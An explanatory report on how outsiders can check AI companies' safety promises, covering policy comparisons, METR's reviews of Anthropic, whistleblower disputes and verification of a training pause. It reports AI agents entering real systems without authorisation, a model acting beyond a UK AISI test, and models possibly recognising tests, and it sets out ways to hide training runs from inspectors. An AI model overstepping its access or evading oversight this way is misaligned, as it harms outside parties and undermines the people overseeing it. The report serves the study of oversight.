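Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable, since a rich company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new one, and Amodei runs one of the richest. But the waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Lawmakers could protect small developers with a revenue threshold like California's. Deciding who writes the tests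 would be harder, since Anthropic would find it easiest to pass tests modelled on its own.

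## How can outsiders tell whether a company is keeping its word?

The waiting period that Amodei proposed would work only if someone could check whether a developer had waited, and companies' voluntary promises have the same problem. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy published online, but the most revealing evidence is usually in internal records, which an evaluator can read only if the company allows it.

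### Comparing old and new texts

Outsiders have caught many changes simply by reading. Journalists noticed that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses two days after the change, and that Google had dropped its weapons pledge on the same day. The method takes a few hours per policy:

1. Collect every dated version. Companies often post old ones, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps copies of pages that companies have changed or deleted.
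2. Copy out each sentence in the old version that commits the company to do something or refrain from it. The usual words are "will", "must" and "commit".
3. Search the new version for the subject of each sentence, because the wording may have changed. Include footnotes, definitions and appendices.
4. Mark each promise as unchanged, loosened, missing or turned into an aim.
5. Compare the results with the company's own list of changes. Anything important that the company left out may be a quiet revision.
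6. Put the date of each change next to the dates of the company's model releases.

Suppose that an invented company replaces its policy in November:

| March text | November text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| We will pause training if a model scores above 20% on the weapons test. | We will pause training if a model scores above 40% on the weapons test. | A higher threshold |
| Outside testers will have four weeks with every model before release. | No sentence on this subject | A deleted duty |
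| We will protect our models against theft by foreign states. | Our goals include protecting our models against theft by foreign states. | A promise relabelled as a goal |

Software that highlights differences between versions would find the first change at once. It is less useful when a company rewrites the whole document, because nearly every line differs. A commitment can also change while its main sentence stays the same. For example, the company could have kept the 20% threshold and switched to a harder test on which every model scores lower.

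xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's limits on hacking tests. This was probably not a breach, because the draft wasn't final and applied only to future models. But someone who read only the final version would not know that xAI had proposed limits that its own model then exceeded.

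Comparing versions of a company's policies takes little besides time, and volunteers, journalists and nonprofits do most of it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that in February 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, has run a public tracker of changes to AI companies' policies. Such comparisons can prove that a promise changed and roughly when, but not whether the company obeyed either version.

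### Is the promise specific enough to check?

Some promises are worded so loosely that no evidence could prove a breach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much twelve companies' frameworks commit them to. SaferAI published the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

The study scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25% if it covered it sketchily, 75% if it covered it in substantial detail and 100% if nothing was missing. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those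 worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each score.

| Area | What the framework should explain | Median score | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how it would discover new ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which measurements show that it has reached the limit | 17% | 39% |
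| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers calculated the 54% in the last column by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion, so no single company earned it. A company could triple the median score using only commitments that at least one competitor has already made, which weakens the excuse that such commitments are impractical. Even the composite score falls well short of the benchmark, though the researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

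Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. These results matter most for if-then commitments, because an outsider can't show that a company ignored its threshold if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference.

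The study took the frameworks at face value, so a company could score well and still break every promise. It also gave credit for having a threshold, even one too high to be useful. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so there may have been a conflict of interest. Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2 of its policy, not the version that dropped the pause commitment.

A high score therefore mainly means that outsiders would be more likely to catch the company if it broke its word. AI Lab Watch, a website that also judged conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, although Meta scored slightly higher in this study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made firmer commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

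### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Once a promise is specific enough to check, outsiders need to know what the company did, and they usually rely on the company's own report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed. It argues that serious harm from misalignment is unlikely because Anthropic's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Even if they did misbehave, the report argues, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, in which case good behaviour in a test would prove little.

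METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They read the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public, but relied on nothing else. So they could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but not whether that evidence was complete.

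Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, and says none affected its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. But METR agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. Each more capable model weakens METR's main reason for agreeing, so its conclusion will soon be out of date.

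METR was much more critical of the report as evidence, calling it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An example with invented numbers shows why METR could accept the conclusion and still reject much of the argument. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a sound model passes the company's tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If a misaligned model would pass 70% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. In the second case, the model is probably fine, but the pass provides very little evidence of that.

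METR's review was useful because METR had seen what Anthropic left out of the public version. People who read only that version would have thought the monitoring was stronger than METR did. But the company's veto is a serious weakness, because outsiders may never hear of a review that it blocks.

### More access, but less to show the public

METR's access has varied between reviews because the company decides what to share. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and other unpublished evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that outside criticism can change what a company publishes.

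For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which bears directly on the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider with good access can therefore question the most important judgment in an if-then commitment, which is whether the condition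 has been met.

METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because it concerned how Anthropic does its research. METR could disclose that there had been redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself was very unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

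### What tests can reveal

Outside testers can independently check a company's claims about a model. For example, tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra.

Tests can also uncover behaviour that the developer had not reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published its findings on 4 August.

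The test carried its own risks because the institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as it normally did until then. The model also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the result is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. The tests showed what the model might do but could not show whether Anthropic was following its rules internally.

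Investigators need records to check whether a company is keeping its word, and the company usually controls those records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million cache entries (items of temporarily stored data). The newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they made their major findings only after OpenAI had given them more complete data. The researchers used AI agents to help read the material, but these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident.

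A company may discover problems while preparing records for an outsider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems without authorisation. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic made this search in good faith, but in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

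METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations, so it doesn't need the companies' fees. It does need their permission.

### Embedded evaluators, auditors and a standards body

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff were getting roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and desks, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto removes the main weakness of the October review, although redactions can still leave a published analysis with little evidence.

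Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026) argues in the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the answer is no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

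The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic looks weaker after METR publicly criticised the company's report in October and questioned in November whether Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold. Friendly evaluators can still be honest, but nobody should have to rely on that, and a company could choose less rigorous evaluators next time.

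Another proposal is an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American brokers. Brokers pay for the authority through fees but can't choose their own examiner, and a government commission oversees it. An AI body would need a similar separation from the companies it tests, because an auditor that the company hires, as the White House accord allows, has reason to keep its client happy.

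Elon Musk suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. They would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults or learn from the model, and a company worried about copying might refuse to take part. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators.

Some companies had already promised audits in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of 90% for committing to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic got 75% for promising an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the company had written a required report without checking whether the report's conclusion was right. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audits.

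Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior". She thought testers also needed agreed methods for measuring risk, a way to report failed checks to others, and a rule that companies must fix what testers find. The White House accord provides no way to report failed checks to the public.

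### What insiders can tell, and what it costs them

Employees can know things that no document records, such as why a manager cancelled a test or whether anyone read the safety report before a launch. They also take the largest personal risk by speaking out, because they may lose their jobs, shares and chance of working elsewhere in a small industry.

Contracts can stop employees from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from those promises. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute later found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that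 the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Anthropic and G42 scored highest for written protections in the framework study, at 90% each. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report possible violations to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer, and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But outsiders learn of a report made through an internal channel only if someone at the company decides to tell them.

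California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who work on serious safety risks and report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. The law does not mention nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives METR confidential files may be taking a much greater legal risk than one who gives them to the attorney general.

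That gap became important on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was.

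The researchers gave their side a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

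OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals were for a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the researchers had violated clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company has good reason to control who receives details of its dangerous models, and someone may break its rules for the sake of safety. Still, a company that invites an evaluator in and then dismisses a researcher over how he spoke to the evaluator owes its remaining staff a clear explanation of what they may say.

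The dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than whether they were justified. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in third-party monitors. If staff now check with a lawyer before answering METR's questions, METR's investigations will be slower and less complete, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

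### Conduct that leaves no record

Some conduct would escape all of these methods. Suppose a manager tells a team in person not to run a test, because the result might show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's policy stays the same, its safety report contains no false statement, and an auditor finds no failed test. Only the people in the room know, and each has a reason to stay silent. Even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could cover only what its systems had saved.

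Companies sometimes report embarrassing facts that nobody else could have found. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's disclosure that it had run unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for such admissions as long as it isn't silently leaving out the worst ones, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is.

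A court can find out more than an evaluator because it can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But it can't obtain a document that nobody wrote, and someone has to be suspicious enough to sue first. A very large training run would be harder to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

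## Could a promise not to train a more powerful model be checked?

In the summer of 2026 several leading developers said they might accept a pause in training, or at least wanted a way to arrange one. None offered to stop alone, so any such pledge depends on whether each developer can find out what the others are doing. Most proposals for checking a pause start with the traces a large training run leaves because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

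### The offers of June and July

On 4 June, Anthropic made the most definite offer, in *When AI builds itself*. The company warned that AI systems might begin to build their own successors, and argued that the world should have the option to slow down. If developers could verify one another's restraint, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did so too. It thought a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

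Anthropic wrote that companies in "multiple countries" would have to stop, without naming the countries. A news agency report in Philstar (2026) took this to mean mainly the United States and China, as did an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, criticised the company for never mentioning China. He considered China's likely refusal perhaps the greatest obstacle.

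OpenAI offered less. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed". They did not promise that OpenAI would stop, or mention verification or China. The Future of Life Institute described all the companies' offers as conditional on American and Chinese developers stopping together under verifiable terms, but that description fits Anthropic's text much better than OpenAI's.

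Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because he didn't see who would monitor it. By 2026 he said he would support a pause. The American standards body he proposed in July would receive new models up to 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Aaron Scher, a researcher quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, doubted that such a body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown.

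On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they said the world lacks. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

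Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening it came out, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and that Sam Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, thought the letter played down the danger.

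None of this is a new commitment to pause. Anthropic's statement comes closest, but it is untested because its conditions have never been met. It may also have weakened. In November Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wanted to slow it down, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic has not withdrawn its June offer, but a rival would have good reason to ask whether it is still willing to pause.

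### What nobody has defined

Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of the offers, including Anthropic's own, specifies any of these.

The gaps would matter as soon as someone tried to act on the offers. If the trigger were AI that greatly speeds up AI research, Anthropic and METR might disagree about whether AI had reached that point, since METR has already questioned Anthropic's judgement of a similar threshold. Without an agreed end point, a developer could declare the danger over as soon as it was ready to train its next model. The offers also leave open whether developers would stop all training or only their largest runs, and whether they would also stop research into better methods.

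A promise not to train "a more powerful model" needs a measure of power. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Compute is the usual substitute because inspectors can estimate it in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they will run.

### Counting the operations

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice. The run then takes

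10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with some 29,000 chips. At 2025 prices these would cost about $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

To check that nobody is doing this, inspectors would go through five steps:

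1. **Declare the chips.** Owners list every AI chip they have, with its serial number and location. Inspectors compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records.
2. **Locate them.** Inspectors visit the data centres and confirm that the chips are there.
3. **Measure their use.** Meters record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them, while owners keep logs of each job.
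4. **Distinguish training from other work.** Inspectors check whether the logs are true.
5. **Search for undeclared sites.** Governments look for chips missing from the lists and for buildings that use suspicious amounts of power.

The fourth step is technically the hardest. When a model answers customers' questions, small groups of chips handle separate requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange updates, so the traffic between them is much heavier. Because traffic alone can mislead, inspectors may also want to choose a few logged jobs at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results match.

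Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips. In 100 days these could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. To hide a run of 10²⁶ among them, the company would have to falsify about 29% of its logs. If a fraction f of the logs is false, inspectors who check n of them at random will find at least one false log with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 29%, seven checks give a 91% chance of catching the company. A run a hundred times smaller would take up 0.3% of the chips' capacity, and inspectors would need about 800 checks for a similar chance. A system that is very good at detecting the largest runs can therefore be poor at detecting small ones.

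Inspectors also have to work fast. The company could finish the large run in 29 days if it used all 100,000 chips, and in theory in three days if it had a million. Late detection makes cheating more attractive, so the largest sites would need continuous monitoring rather than an annual visit.

### The strictest published design

The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre.

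The limit is low because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It would stop developers from repeating training runs they have already done, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

At the speed assumed above, a 16-chip cluster would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so the cap on chips would stop a small group with only one cluster. But the same cluster would need only 18 days to reach 10²², so many people could do unapproved runs of that size without breaking the cap.

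### Four ways around the count

A cheat could spread the work across several small clusters. Eighteen clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. Each site would be within the cap, and the chips would cost about $9 million in total, which many companies and every government could afford. Slow links between distant sites would reduce efficiency, but even if the cheat lost half, it would need only 36 sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take more than 1,800 sites, which would be far harder to keep secret.

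**Training more efficiently.** If algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, a developer that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 10,300 in a year and 1,300 in three years. A fixed limit on operations would then allow steadily more capable models. AI may make algorithms improve faster. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program, and the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The company warns that this does not measure the speed-up in real training, but inspectors could not safely assume that efficiency will keep improving at the old rate.

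**Distillation.** A developer can train a model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher) and gain much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. The compute count would include the student's training but not the teacher's. AI companies already try to prevent distillation. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model partly for this reason, as its chief scientist explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Distillation threatens a pause less than the other methods do, because a student usually stays behind its teacher. It mainly helps weaker developers catch up while the leaders pause.

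**Improving a model after pretraining.** Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, used to take nearly all the compute. Developers now also gain a lot from reinforcement learning afterwards, and from giving models tools or more time to think. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so it may look like ordinary customer use to an inspector who sees only network traffic. A careful agreement would count the compute used for reinforcement learning too, but it could do little about improvements that take almost no compute, such as better tools.

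Anthropic's 2024 estimate suggests that if governments had frozen compute while algorithms and post-training improvements continued to advance, effective compute would still have grown more than 8-fold a year, compared with 35-fold without the freeze. On a logarithmic scale, the freeze would have removed only about 40% of the progress.

But those two sources of progress might not have continued at the same pace. Pachocki writes that progress in algorithms "tends to correlate with access to compute", because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. If he is right, a limit on compute also slows the search for ways around it. His company is well placed to know, but it has also spent heavily on the belief that compute drives progress.

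Scher and colleagues don't rely on this effect. They would also ban some research into better algorithms, the way governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Such a ban would be very difficult to police, since a researcher can have a good idea without using a monitored chip. It would also be hard to draft. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out that a pause has to allow the safety research it is meant to make time for, and insights from that research often make models more capable too.

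### Comparing the sources of evidence

Scher and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence, because each leaves gaps that another can fill. The ratings below are rough.

| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and supply-chain tracking | Could begin within months for new chips; older ones are harder to find | Low; reveals how many chips each owner has | Low |
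| On-site inspection | Could begin at large declared sites once governments agree and train inspectors | High; inspectors work close to trade secrets and military systems | Moderate; needs permanent staff at the largest sites |
| Chips that attest to their own use | Probably years away in a form that a government could not tamper with | Fairly low, if chips report only totals | High at first; owners may have to replace or refit old chips |
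| Intelligence and interviews | Governments already do this | High for the people questioned | Low at first, because the agencies exist |

Chip records are the natural place to begin because few companies make advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Total AI computing capacity is also growing quickly, by more than 300% a year since 2022 according to Goldstein. If that continued, capacity would quadruple in a year, and records that began today would then cover about three quarters of it. The untracked quarter could still support many forbidden training runs, so governments would also have to search for older chips.

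A chip designed to report its own use would count the computations it performs and sign the count with a secret key built into the hardware. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the owner's data. But a government that holds the chip for years can open it and try to extract the key. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access and rely on the hardware only when it is ready.

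Interviews with staff can reveal a secret training run that technical monitoring misses. Suppose 200 people know about the run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. There is then an 87% chance that at least one of them does. But the automation that makes developers want a pause could also reduce the number of witnesses. Anthropic says AI increasingly lets companies do the same work with a tenth of the staff. If AI cut the number of people who know about the run from 200 to 20, the chance of a report would fall to 18%.

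### Could adequate checks begin soon?

Scher and colleagues think their system would be sufficient if governments introduced it today, but less so if they waited, as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. They concede that the political will doesn't exist. They also list serious drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and some governments could abuse their new powers over computing.

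Anthropic was less confident in June, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear test, but not a training run. The company cited the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but noted that such verification systems took decades to build.

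Others doubt that enough governments would take part. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that some do not want to. Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, replies that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. That delay would be far from permanent but could still be worthwhile.

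The sceptics are right about small runs. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations would depend on finding 18 rooms of chips in a large country, which no one could promise to do. The optimists have the better case about runs of 10²⁶ or more, because inspectors can count chips, read meters and repeat logged jobs without waiting for new hardware. Governments could use these checks to enforce a ban on the very largest runs for a year or two. After that, they would have to lower the limit as training became more efficient, and each reduction would make cheating harder to detect.

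In practice, access is a bigger obstacle than technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. METR's staff inside Anthropic can probably tell whether the company has started a large training run that it declared to them, and they can look for signs of undeclared runs. But a Chinese developer would have to trust an American nonprofit's word, and METR has no similar team inside a Chinese company. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it gives neither country the right to enter the other's data centres.

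### How much doubt a pause can survive

The checks may not have to be perfect. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country races ahead alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To see how much cheating the country could tolerate, suppose it values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero, all of which are invented values. If both go slowly, it can expect 90% of 70, or 63. Racing alone gives it 50% of 100, or 50, so it prefers to go slowly if its rival does. If the rival races, going slowly gives it 40% of 40, or 16,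 while joining the race gives it 33, assuming each is equally likely to win.

Let q be the chance that the rival is secretly racing. Going slowly is the better choice as long as

63(1 − q) + 16q ≥ 50(1 − q) + 33q,

which means that q can be as high as 43%. On these numbers the country should keep to the pause even if it is far from sure of its rival, and fairly crude inspections might be enough.

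The result depends heavily on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. If the country thought that racing alone carried only a 10% risk of extinction, its expected payoff would be 90 from racing alone and 63 from a joint pause. It would then cheat even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Carlsmith acknowledges that some governments and companies may see the risks this way. Inspectors could catch them cheating but could not make them want a pause.
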